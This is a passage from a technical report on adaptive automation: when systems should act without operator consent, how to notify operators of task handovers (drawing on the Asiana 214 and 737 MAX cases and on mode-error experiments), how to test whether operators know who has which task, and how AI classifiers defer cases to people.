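Separate thresholds cannot correct a detector that is often wrong, and a detector can be wrong surprisingly often if the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose that a controller is overloaded 5 percent of the time, and that a detector catches 80 percent of overloads but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of the checks when there is no overload. In 1,000 checks:

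- The controller is overloaded in 50, and the detector catches 40 of these.
- The controller is not overloaded in 950, and the detector raises a false alarm in 95 of these.
- Of the 135 alarms, 40 are correct, or about 30 percent.

If the computer took over a conflict at every alarm, seven out of ten takeovers would be unnecessary. Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct alarms much more than catching more overloads would. If the detector caught every overload, 34 percent of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 80 percent of overloads but raised false alarms in only 2 percent of the checks without an overload, 68 percent would be correct.

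This makes laboratory accuracy hard to interpret. The program used by Aricò and colleagues was right 75 percent of the time on data split equally between easy and hard traffic. If it were that accurate on each kind, and only 5 percent of a real shift was hard, about 14 percent of its alarms would be correct. Averaging over 30 seconds should raise that share, but a designer would need data from ordinary shifts to know by how much.

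Vogl warns that errors in two sensors may have a common cause, which limits the value of requiring the sensors to agree as a remedy. If head movement disturbs both an EEG and an eye tracker, for example, their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

### When waiting for consent costs too much

Frequent false alarms are a reason for a system to ask before it acts. Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, gives the main argument against always asking: a person with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Some experiments that Inagaki reviews support this. Harris and colleagues found that when workload might change abruptly, starting automation by hand could be less beneficial than letting the computer start it. They also found that tired participants were less likely to switch on automation when they should have used it.

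Asking for consent can also slow the work. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a leak inside a nuclear reactor's steam generator. The operators and the automation finished soonest, on average, when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed the action. The operators' mental workload was lowest when the automation acted and informed them afterwards. Waiting for approval gave neither the shortest average time nor the lowest workload.

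Inagaki's most detailed case is an engine failure during take-off. Every take-off has a decision speed, called V1. The pilot should stop the aircraft if an engine fails below V1, but should take off and then make an emergency landing if the aircraft has already reached V1. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and begin to slow the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

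In a 2000 mathematical analysis, Inagaki proved that this decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The model compares the expected losses from each choice after an alert. When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should decide. When it is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because they can't tell whether the engine has failed, the computer should decide. Between these extremes, the answer depends on the situation. Inagaki later developed the argument with Thomas Sheridan in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012), which uses probability theory to justify letting a machine take authority on its own initiative.

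A better display can sometimes remove the need to skip consent. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it with almost no time to think. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than a conventional one. However, Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

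### A rule for acting without consent

Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) explain that an earlier analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman considered only whether the human or the machine would make the right decision, and that Inagaki's also considered whether the decision would come in time. A simplified version of this reasoning gives a rule that designers can apply to other systems. Let:

- *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, given the alarm
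- *q* be the probability that the operator responds in time if it is real
- *L* be the loss if the response comes too late
- *F* be the cost of a needless intervention

| | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| System waits for the operator | *L* if the operator is late, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| System acts at once | 0 | *F* |

If the system waits, there is a loss only when the hazard is real and the operator is late, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. If the system acts, there is a cost only when the hazard is not real, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. The system should therefore act without consent if:

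*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*F*

The rule assumes that the system's action always works and does no harm when the hazard is real. It also assumes that a timely response by the operator prevents the whole loss, that the operator does nothing costly after a false alarm, and that the system gains nothing by waiting for more information. *L* and *F* must be in the same units.

Suppose a combat aircraft is diving towards the ground and the pilot has not responded to a warning. Let *p* be 0.9, *q* be 0.2, *L* be 1,000 and *F* be 5. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 720 if the system waits and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if it acts, so the system should act.

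For the overload detector in the earlier example, *p* is about 0.3. Let *L* be 100 and *F* be 5, and suppose that with several minutes to spare, the chance *q* that an overloaded controller accepts an offer of help in time is 0.9. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3 if the system asks before taking work and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 if it takes work without asking, so it should ask. If only a few seconds remain and *q* falls to 0.5, the expected loss from asking rises to 15, and the system should act without asking. A system could therefore ask first and act later if it gets no answer, much as authority moves from pilot to computer in Inagaki's analysis of take-offs.

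A needless intervention can also be almost harmless. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after the pilots tried to climb in response to a ground warning but left the speed brakes extended. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes at the same time. There would therefore have been almost no reason to ask for consent.

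The assumption that the system's action always works is often false. If the action succeeds with probability *s*, the condition becomes *p*(*s* − *q*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*F*, so the system must at least be more likely to succeed than the operator. This is a strong argument against forcing work *onto* an inattentive person, because the action's success then depends on that person. In the driving experiment, when the car responded to distraction by making the driver steer, the largest deviation from the centre of the lane was typically 3.14 metres, almost twice as large as in the backup mode.

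### Announcing a change and acting at once

A system that skips consent can still inform the operator before it acts. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, places this at level 6.5 on Sheridan's scale. The computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it immediately, leaving no time for a veto. Level 6 allows time for a veto, and at level 7 the computer tells the person only after it has acted. Inagaki and two colleagues introduced level 6.5 in 1997 for emergencies in which automatic action is essential but might surprise the operator.

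Whether a veto is practical depends on the time available. The collision-avoidance system on airliners gives its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. A ground-proximity warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, and the driver may have little training. Inagaki gives the example of someone driving fast on a dark night who gets a warning about an obstacle but sees nothing. If the driver spends those seconds wondering whether the alarm is false, the car may have to brake by itself.

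Even with enough time, operators may not follow good advice. In July 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany although both had collision-avoidance systems. The systems instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb, but both descended. Neither system had the authority to fly the manoeuvre itself. The collision does not prove that they should have had it, because such systems occasionally give unnecessary instructions, and pilots can now ignore an instruction they are certain is wrong.

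Automatic ground-collision avoidance for combat aircraft is a compromise, because it takes over only if the pilot does not respond to a warning. It limits needless interventions, since a pilot who is already pulling up hard does not trigger one. Inagaki describes how the system works but gives no figures on its use in service. Judging whether it should have this authority would require knowing how many aircraft it had saved, how often it had intervened needlessly, and how many crashes it had failed to prevent.

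### When nobody knows the probabilities

The main objection to the rule is that designers rarely know *p* or *q*. Overload may be more or less common in real operation than in a simulator, which changes the share of alarms that are correct. The chance that an operator responds in time depends on who they are, how tired they are and what else they are doing.

Introducing the system can also change *q*. In an experiment that Inagaki describes, 20 students drove a simulated car with a cruise control that could brake only gently. In the first three trials, they had to judge when the car ahead was braking too hard for the system to match. In the next seven, they got an alert when this happened. In the eleventh trial the alert failed, and they reacted significantly later than before. Similarly, drivers with the backup steering looked away from the road more than drivers who always had to steer.

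If operators respond less often because they expect the machine to act, *q* falls, and the rule then favours automatic action even more strongly. A designer who estimated *q* only after introducing the system could conclude that operators had always been too slow to be trusted with the decision. The designer should first estimate *q* from operators who do not yet have the automatic action, and measure it again later.

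The rule can still be useful with rough estimates, because a designer can work out how far off the estimates would have to be to change the decision. In the diving aircraft example, the system should act if at least about one alarm in 160 is real. That leaves a large margin for error, although pilots might switch the system off long before false alarms became that common. In the overload example, the better choice changes from asking to acting if *q* falls from 0.90 to 0.88. A designer is unlikely to know *q* that precisely, so the calculation cannot justify taking work from a controller who has time to answer.

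## Telling operators what has changed and testing that they know

Operators who did not start a change of allocation depend on the system to tell them about it. They can also need a notice when they act themselves, because pressing one control may unintentionally change something else. Two sets of accident investigations describe crews who received no such notice or missed the one they received.

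### Asiana 214: a change the crew caused but did not notice

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarizes the findings of its investigation in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777. An instructor sat beside him, and a third pilot observed.

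The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the crew lost automatic control of its speed in three steps:

1. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, expecting a faster descent. Less than a minute earlier, however, he had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the autopilot began to climb.
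2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. Moving the levers made the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, switch to a mode called HOLD. In this mode it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed.

The cockpit display announced the new mode for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. In *Lasting Impact*, Rosenkrans (2015) reports that William Bramble, one of the investigators, explained that the crew were busy because they had mismanaged the descent, and that the instructor was changing the flaps when the pilot flying selected flight level change. The pilot flying also did not call out his selection, though doing so could have drawn the instructor's attention to it.

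The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working", according to the NTSB report quoted in *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014). He also thought it would always keep the aircraft above a minimum safe speed, but that feature did not work in HOLD. The aircraft passed through 500 feet at the correct speed of 137 knots, but its engines were idling and it was still slowing. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. When the instructor remarked, "It's low," the pilot flying apparently thought this referred to height and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further.

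The word "HOLD" also didn't make clear who or what was controlling the speed. Lacagnina describes an earlier stage of the same approach, at 6,300 feet, when the autothrottle was in HOLD and the autopilot was maintaining the speed by raising or lowering the nose. After the pilot disconnected the autopilot, the same word meant that the crew had to control the speed themselves. A display that showed who or what was responsible for speed would have changed from "autopilot" to "pilot" at that moment.

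The crew nearly triggered, by accident, another rule that would have saved them. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, explains that the autothrottle would have resumed control of speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. The pilots switched each one off, but never both at once. Boeing's manuals did not mention the informal practice of switching both off and then one back on. Few pilots could keep track of who controls the speed if it depends on such combinations of switches.

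A better notice might not have prevented the accident. The NTSB also blamed the badly managed descent, gaps in training, fatigue, and the crew's delay in abandoning the landing. Rosenkrans reports that a ground instructor said he had warned this pilot's class about the autothrottle exception. Evidently, a classroom warning cannot replace a notice that pilots see or hear when the exception applies.

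### The 737 MAX: a function that acted without a command

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. It operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

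Two of these aircraft crashed after a sensor gave false readings, killing all 189 people on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and all 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Control of the stabilizer passed back and forth between the pilots and MCAS, so this was implicit allocation. In *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, PBS quotes Indonesia's investigators as saying that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included any information about MCAS.

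The crews received plenty of alerts, but not about MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes these alerts, drawing on the preliminary accident reports. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The signs of what MCAS was doing were physical: a trim wheel turned in the cockpit, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped.

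Some actions of the pilots who died give clues to what they believed. The Lion Air first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and speed, so the crew were at least partly occupied with their instruments. MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few movements. They never used the two switches that would have disconnected the electric motor from the stabilizer.

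A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the stabilizer motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. They worked out what was happening by experiment, which takes time and some luck.

The Ethiopian crew also discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that they later turned the motor back on, after which MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the aircraft dived. They seem to have identified the right system but still could not recover. So telling operators who has control is not enough if the system is in a state they cannot manage when they take it back.

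Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement by moving the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would have. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots got none of the other alerts the fault would have caused. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize and counter the movement. On the two accident flights and the flight the day before the first accident, the three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, writes that Indonesia's final report also blamed maintenance and pilot errors, so the missing notice was only part of the cause.

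### Mode errors when the computer makes the change

Accidents show how confusion can arise but not how common it is. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, a report for NASA, Montgomery (2001) counted mode errors in two experiments with students.

In the first study, 17 students ran an imaginary plant. Their main task was to keep the water in two reservoirs between set limits. They also had to reset any of four gauges that rose too high and click on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauge task. A label above the gauges always showed whether they were in manual or automation mode, and a tone sounded whenever the computer changed the mode.

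In some runs, the student both handed the gauge task to the computer and took it back. In others, the computer took over the task when performance fell below a threshold, and the student took it back. In still others, the computer both took the task and returned it. Montgomery counted a mode error when a student tried to reset a gauge that the computer was handling, and divided the number of errors by the number of screen updates during automation.

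| Who switched the gauge task | Average updates in automation | Mode errors per 100 updates in automation |
|---|---|---|
| Student, both ways | 19 | 1.4 |
| Computer took it, student took it back | 53 | 6.1 |
| Computer, both ways | 30 | 9.4 |

All these differences in error rates were statistically significant. Each change the computer made came with a tone and a new label, but students still made at least four times as many mode errors as when they switched the task themselves. A tone and a label are therefore not enough to show that a system has informed its operators.

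Some of the errors may have been slips rather than false beliefs. A student who was already reaching for a key when the computer took the task might press it before they could stop. If this happened once after every transfer, automation periods of 20 updates would produce 5 errors per 100 updates, while periods of 10 updates would produce 10 errors. Frequent switching would then raise the error rate even if students were no more confused. Montgomery considers frequent switching as an explanation but thinks students more likely lost track because the computer merely informed them of changes. Recording how soon each error followed a transfer would have helped separate the two explanations.

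The measure also left out the more dangerous error of ignoring a gauge because one thinks the computer is still handling it. Students reset 87 percent of high gauges when the computer both took over the task and handed it back, compared with 93 percent when they took it back themselves. The lower score could partly reflect gauges they ignored because they hadn't noticed that the task was theirs again, but they also spent more time doing the task by hand, which lowered the score anyway.

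### Having the operator make the change after a signal

In the second experiment, Montgomery tested a compromise, assisted explicit allocation with approval, with 18 students. The computer sounded a tone when it determined that the gauge task should pass from the student to the computer or back, and the student pressed a key to transfer it. If the student ignored the tone and performance did not recover, the mode label changed colour with later tones, from white through blue, green and yellow to red. In other runs, the computer took the task by itself and the student took it back, as before.

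Montgomery concludes that involving the students reduced mode errors, but the evidence is indirect. In the first experiment, students made more errors when the computer switched the task both ways than when it only took the task. In the second, errors did not differ significantly between signalled two-way switching and the computer only taking the task, so the extra errors seemed to have disappeared. But the experiments used different students and levels of difficulty, and no group experienced both signalled and automatic two-way switching. Students again made the fewest mode errors, 1.1 per 100 updates, when they decided on every change themselves, although this advantage was significant only when the main task was hard.

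The signals also lowered performance. When changes were signalled, students reset 90 percent of high gauges, compared with 95 percent when the computer took the task automatically, mainly because they left the task automated for less time. A designer has to weigh this loss against the chance that signals reduce confusion, which Montgomery's results make plausible but do not establish.

Making the computer wait before it switched modes also helped. In some runs it switched as soon as performance crossed the threshold, and in others only if performance kept getting worse for two more updates. With the second rule, students scored more points overall and made fewer mode errors at medium difficulty. They also spent less time in automation, so they had fewer opportunities to become confused. Preventing unnecessary changes may improve awareness as much as announcing each change better.

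### What happened when aviators got more information

A more recent experiment separated who makes the change from how much information the screen shows. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In each of four ten-minute sessions, the aviators did four tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning a radio, keeping a moving circle on a target, and managing fuel. The system could automate any of these tasks. It estimated the aviators' workload from what the tasks demanded at each moment, without measuring the aviators.

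With *voluntary* handoff, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. With *forced* handoff, only the system could automate a task or return it to the aviator. Both displays had the switches for each task. The *transparent* display also had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act, with some controls over how the system made its decisions. The *opaque* display did not have this panel.

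The researchers used freeze probes with questions at three levels: perception (what was on the display), comprehension (what it meant) and projection (what would happen next). One comprehension question was which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round. In the table, a perfect score on each of the three awareness measures is 1.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
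|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating (TLX, out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

The clearest result is that aviators understood the situation better with voluntary handoff, whichever display they had. This fits Montgomery's finding that people who make a change themselves are less likely to lose track of it. However, voluntary handoff significantly lowered scores for perception, another kind of awareness, perhaps because considering the suggestions took attention away from the instruments.

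Forced handoff also prevented aviators from taking a task back, as the implicit mode did in the first SPECTRA trials. The experiment therefore does not show how well they would have understood the system's changes if they could have reversed them. The comprehension question was about which tasks *had been* automated, so an aviator could answer it correctly and still be wrong about who was handling the radio at that moment.

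Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, based on a statistical test that combined ten measures, including task scores, pupil size and ratings. But the aviators' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. Only two measures did, multitasking efficiency and responses to the warning lights, and the published averages for both were better with the transparent display. The averages for projection also favour the transparent display, although the text of the study credits the opaque one. Unless the researchers resolve these contradictions, designers should not treat the increase in workload as established. The averages and the text do agree that aviators with the extra panel scored lower on comprehension, mostly with forced handoff, and looked back less often at the moving circle and the fuel task, which the study treats as a sign of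 poorer awareness.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether to announce changes. The extra panel showed why the system might change the allocation, but every aviator could already see from the switches who had each task. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the panel during demanding work and making it available on request. That may be sensible for explanations, but it doesn't justify hiding the allocation itself.

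They also treat looking less at automated tasks as a sign of trust. Aviators looked less at the fuel task during automation when handoff was voluntary. But the automation achieved only about 80 percent of a perfect score on the fuel task, so some checking was justified, and looking less could equally have been a sign of complacency.

### Designing the notice

The US rule for cockpit alerts, which the NTSB quotes in its report on the 737 MAX, requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do. Crews must also be able to detect and understand alerts easily in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur at once. Applied to a change of allocation, this means telling the operator which activity has been reallocated, who has it now, and what the operator has to do.

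How strong the notice should be depends on what happens if the operator misses it:

| Change | If the operator misses it | Suitable notice |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes an item | Both may act on it | A sound and a mark on the item at the moment of change, or slightly before if the operator may be acting on it |
| The machine returns an item | Nobody acts on it | A warning in advance, with the machine keeping the item until the operator accepts |
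| The machine fails and cannot continue | Nobody acts on it | An immediate alert that names the item and repeats until someone acts |
| The operator's action has a side effect on the automation | The operator relies on help that has stopped | An immediate message about the effect, such as "Automatic speed control off" |

**Timing** matters most when work returns to a person. Someone who has not been following a conflict between two aircraft needs time to understand it before taking over. In the experiment on distracted driving, the 1.4-second warning would have been far too short for a driver looking elsewhere, but the car first waited until the driver had looked at the road for a while. Designers can check for such signs of readiness in addition to giving a warning. When the machine takes over work in an emergency, there may only be time to notify the person as it acts.

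The notice should use a sense that the work leaves free. The Asiana pilots had a visual notice when their eyes were on other things, and they might have noticed a sound. But Montgomery's students had a tone for every change, so a sound alone may attract attention without showing what has changed. A spoken message can name the item, although it will compete with the radio in a cockpit or control room. Touch works only if the signal stands out from what the operator already feels. Bramble notes that the Asiana pilot had not adjusted the trim and was already pulling the control column with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so he was less likely to notice it getting heavier as the aircraft slowed.

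An acknowledgement shows that the operator has responded, but people can press a button out of habit without taking in the message. Asking for an action connected with the item, such as clicking on the two aircraft in conflict, is better than having one "OK" button for everything. In a crew, saying the change aloud also gives a colleague a chance to catch a mistake. Each acknowledgement takes time, so designers should require them mainly for work that returns to a person. If the operator does not respond, the system should alert them through another sense or alert another person, because changing the colour of a label, as in Montgomery's experiment, will not help someone who is not looking at it.

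Operators also need a permanent display of who is responsible for what, because a notice disappears and they may have missed it. The display should be on the item itself, such as the aircraft's label on the radar screen, since operators look there before they act. It should name the party responsible, not the internal state of a device. CODA's separate columns for the controller's tasks and the assistant's tasks are one way to do this, as long as controllers look at them before they act on an aircraft.

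Suppose a computer has been resolving the conflict between AFR124 and BAW456 and needs to return it to the controller. Thirty seconds before the handover, a voice says, "AFR124 and BAW456, please take over", and both labels flash. The computer keeps working on the conflict until the controller clicks on the pair, when the labels change to the controller's colour. If the controller hasn't clicked after ten seconds, the computer alerts the planning controller as well. The controller can open an explanation of why the computer is returning the conflict, but does not have to read it before taking over. These times are illustrative, and a designer would have to test them with busy controllers.

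### Testing whether operators know who has what

A designer can test a notice with an *ownership test*, which asks operators directly who is responsible for each item. It adapts the freeze probe and adds two checks on behaviour:

1. **Simulate realistic work.** Use operators who would do the real job, and include changes in both directions. Some should happen at the busiest moments, when operators are most likely to miss a notice.
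2. **Freeze the simulation and hide the screen.** Do this at unpredictable times, including a few seconds after some of the changes. For each item, ask whether the operator, the machine, a colleague or nobody is handling it, and allow "don't know" as an answer.
3. **Compare the answers with the system's log.** Score the items that recently changed hands separately. If the controller has eight of ten conflicts, someone who always answers "me" will get 80 percent right without knowing anything about the allocation.
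4. **Count mode errors in separate runs without freezes.** Repeated questions about ownership remind operators to keep track of it, so their behaviour in the first runs may be unusually good. Count actions on items the machine has, and failures to act on items it has returned. Record the time since the last change, to distinguish slips from lasting confusion.
5. **Make the automation fail.** For example, let the computer stop resolving a conflict that it still appears to have. Measure how long the operator takes to notice and whether they recover in time.

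The test should reproduce everything that would accompany the failure in real operation. Boeing's test left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would cause, which made the pilots' job easier than it was on the accident flights. The failure should also come after a long period of reliable automation, when operators are most likely to be complacent. Each participant can be truly surprised only once, because afterwards they will expect another failure.

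How quickly the operator has to notice depends on the hazard. On the Asiana approach, a delay of 17 to 24 seconds was too long. A controller with five minutes to resolve a conflict could take that long to notice, provided enough time remained to work out a solution.

### What 60 handovers without an error can show

If a team tests 60 handovers and operators correctly identify who has the item every time, the result doesn't show that the notice works perfectly, because a notice that fails occasionally could easily produce the same result.

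Let *p* be the true probability that an operator is wrong after a handover. If the handovers are independent, the probability of no errors in *n* handovers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 5 percent, or one handover in 20. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of handovers, here 3/60. At an error rate just under the limit, a controller with 40 handovers in a shift would make about two mistakes.

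| Handovers tested without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single error in 60 handovers would raise the limit to about 7.7 percent.

These limits are too optimistic if the handovers are not independent. Sixty handovers might come from six controllers who did ten each, and a controller who misunderstands the display once is likely to do so again. In the extreme case, where some controllers always make the mistake and others never do, the effective sample size is six, and the share of controllers who would make the mistake could be as high as 39 percent. Testing many people a few times each is therefore better than testing a few people many times.

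The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 50 of the handovers took place in light traffic and 10 in heavy traffic, the error rate in heavy traffic could be as high as 26 percent, because only those 10 handovers count towards it. A team that cares mainly about heavy traffic should do most of its testing under those conditions.

Repeating the test until the notice passes makes the result misleading. A notice that fails 2 percent of the time has about a 30 percent chance of producing no errors in 60 handovers. If the team runs the test three times, the chance of at least one error-free run is about 65 percent. The team should set the number of handovers and the acceptable error rate beforehand, and report every run.

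Few teams could run the roughly 3,000 handovers needed to show an error rate below one in a thousand, and for some work even that rate would be too high. Where a collision could result if an operator misses that work has been handed back, a designer cannot rely on a test of the notice alone. The machine should keep the work until the operator accepts it, or stop safely if it cannot continue.

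## AI systems that decide which work goes to a person

The triggers in the previous experiments responded to the operator's workload, body signals or performance, or to events. Many AI systems use the model's confidence in its own answer instead. The model receives every case first, handles those it is likely to get right, and passes the rest to a person. This is implicit allocation, because the person does not choose which cases to receive.

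### When a model should pass a case on

Madras and colleagues introduced the name *learning to defer* for this approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). For each case, the model either gives the system's final answer or outputs PASS, and the system then uses the person's answer. An older method, rejection learning, trained models to withhold doubtful answers without considering who would take over. Learning to defer trains the model on the results of the whole system, including the person's mistakes.

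The model should pass a case on when its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out a formal version. If the model answers, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If it passes the case on, the loss is:

*c* = *α* × (1 if the person is wrong, otherwise 0) + *β*

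Here *α* is the weight given to the person's errors and *β* is the fixed cost of asking. If the person's errors count as much as the model's, *α* is 1, and the model should pass the case on if:

P(model is wrong) > P(person is wrong) + *β*

Suppose a model sorts patients' letters into urgent and routine, and a nurse can do the same. The penalty is 100 points for each mistake and 4 points for the nurse's time on each request.

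| Letter | Chance the model is wrong | Chance the nurse is wrong | Expected loss if the model answers | Expected loss if the nurse answers | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Model |
| B | 20% | 5% | 20 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Nurse |
| C | 30% | 28% | 30 | 28 + 4 = 32 | Model |

Letter C shows how this rule differs from a simple confidence threshold. A system that passed on every letter with a confidence below 75 percent would send C to the nurse, who would be barely more accurate than the model. Under the deferral rule, the model keeps C. But a 30 percent chance of error may be unacceptable whoever answers, in which case a designer would have to add a third option, such as phoning the patient.

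The model also has to learn which cases the person tends to get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that a model with limited data or capacity can gain by concentrating on those cases. Identifying them requires the person's answers to many cases, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses the cost of collecting these answers. Once the system is in use, the person answers only the cases the model passes on, so the system stops learning how well the person would have handled the others. Its rule for passing on cases may therefore become outdated when the staff change, for example when new nurses join.

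### What the person never sees

The person sees none of the cases the model keeps, including those it gets wrong. Suppose the model keeps 900 of 1,000 letters, with an estimated error rate of 2 percent, or 18 letters. If the model is overconfident and the true rate is 5 percent, it makes 45 mistakes. The nurse receives the same 100 letters either way and cannot tell from them how many mistakes the model made on the other 900.

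The remedy is to have someone check a random sample of the kept cases. A colleague who checked 90 of the 900 letters would find four or five mistakes on average if the true error rate were 5 percent, and about two if it were 2 percent. One check could not reliably distinguish the two rates, but repeated checks would. The sample has to be random because the check is testing the model's confidence. A colleague who checked only the least confident of the kept answers could miss mistakes the model made with high confidence.

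### People delegating to an AI, and an AI delegating to people

A person could apply the same rule in reverse, keeping the cases they are sure about and giving the rest to the machine. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared delegation in the two directions in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2022.

In a 2018 experiment, 449 online workers classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. They chose from ten labels for each photograph and earned five cents for every correct answer. The AI was an image classifier that scored how likely each label was to be right. One group worked alone, while a second group could give any image to the AI. The second group knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answers.

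A third group also classified every image, and the researchers later worked out what would have happened if the AI had delegated images to each of them. The AI would have delegated an image if its highest score for that image was below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
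| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Every image goes to whichever party would get it right | 89.9% |

People who could delegate images to the AI did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they would have done better by delegating every image. When the AI delegated images to people, the combined result was better than either achieved alone. Only 3 of the 146 pairings of a person with the AI did worse than the AI by itself. Even people who were less accurate than the AI improved the result, because they made mistakes on different images.

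A second experiment, with 453 people, investigated why people delegated badly. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Some received advice to delegate every image they rated below 4, and for others a program delegated those images automatically. The share of images delegated rose from 13 percent without advice to about 34 percent with either method. Accuracy rose only from 74.8 percent to 76.7 percent with advice and 77.5 percent with automatic delegation, which is about what the AI achieved alone.

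Participants were therefore willing to delegate but chose the wrong images. Their certainty was a good guide to accuracy on easier images, which at least 70 percent of people classified correctly, but on harder images it was unrelated to how many people were right. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability *metaknowledge*, knowledge of what one knows. The SPECTRA trials left open whether the number of cases that go to the machine matters more than who selects them. In this study, changing who selected the cases helped a lot, but more than doubling their number helped little.

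In a third experiment, some participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every image. This feedback changed neither their accuracy nor how often they delegated. But these participants, tested in 2021, were right only about 54 percent of the time, far less often than the earlier groups, so many may not have been trying very hard.

Giving people better information before they delegate may help more. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024, final version 2025) found that people and an AI did better together when the people had information about the AI and the task before deciding what to delegate. Poor delegation may thus be partly due to the interface, as it was for Bailey's students with their ten-second button.

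The advantage of letting the AI delegate depends on how well its scores match its accuracy. In the first experiment the match was almost perfect: the AI's average score was 76.9 percent, and it classified 77 images correctly. When the researchers later reduced the resolution of the images, the AI's accuracy fell to 54 percent. Letting the AI delegate still raised accuracy to about 63 percent with the best threshold, and almost any threshold was better than leaving all the images to one party. This is good evidence that the method tolerates some mismatch between scores and accuracy.

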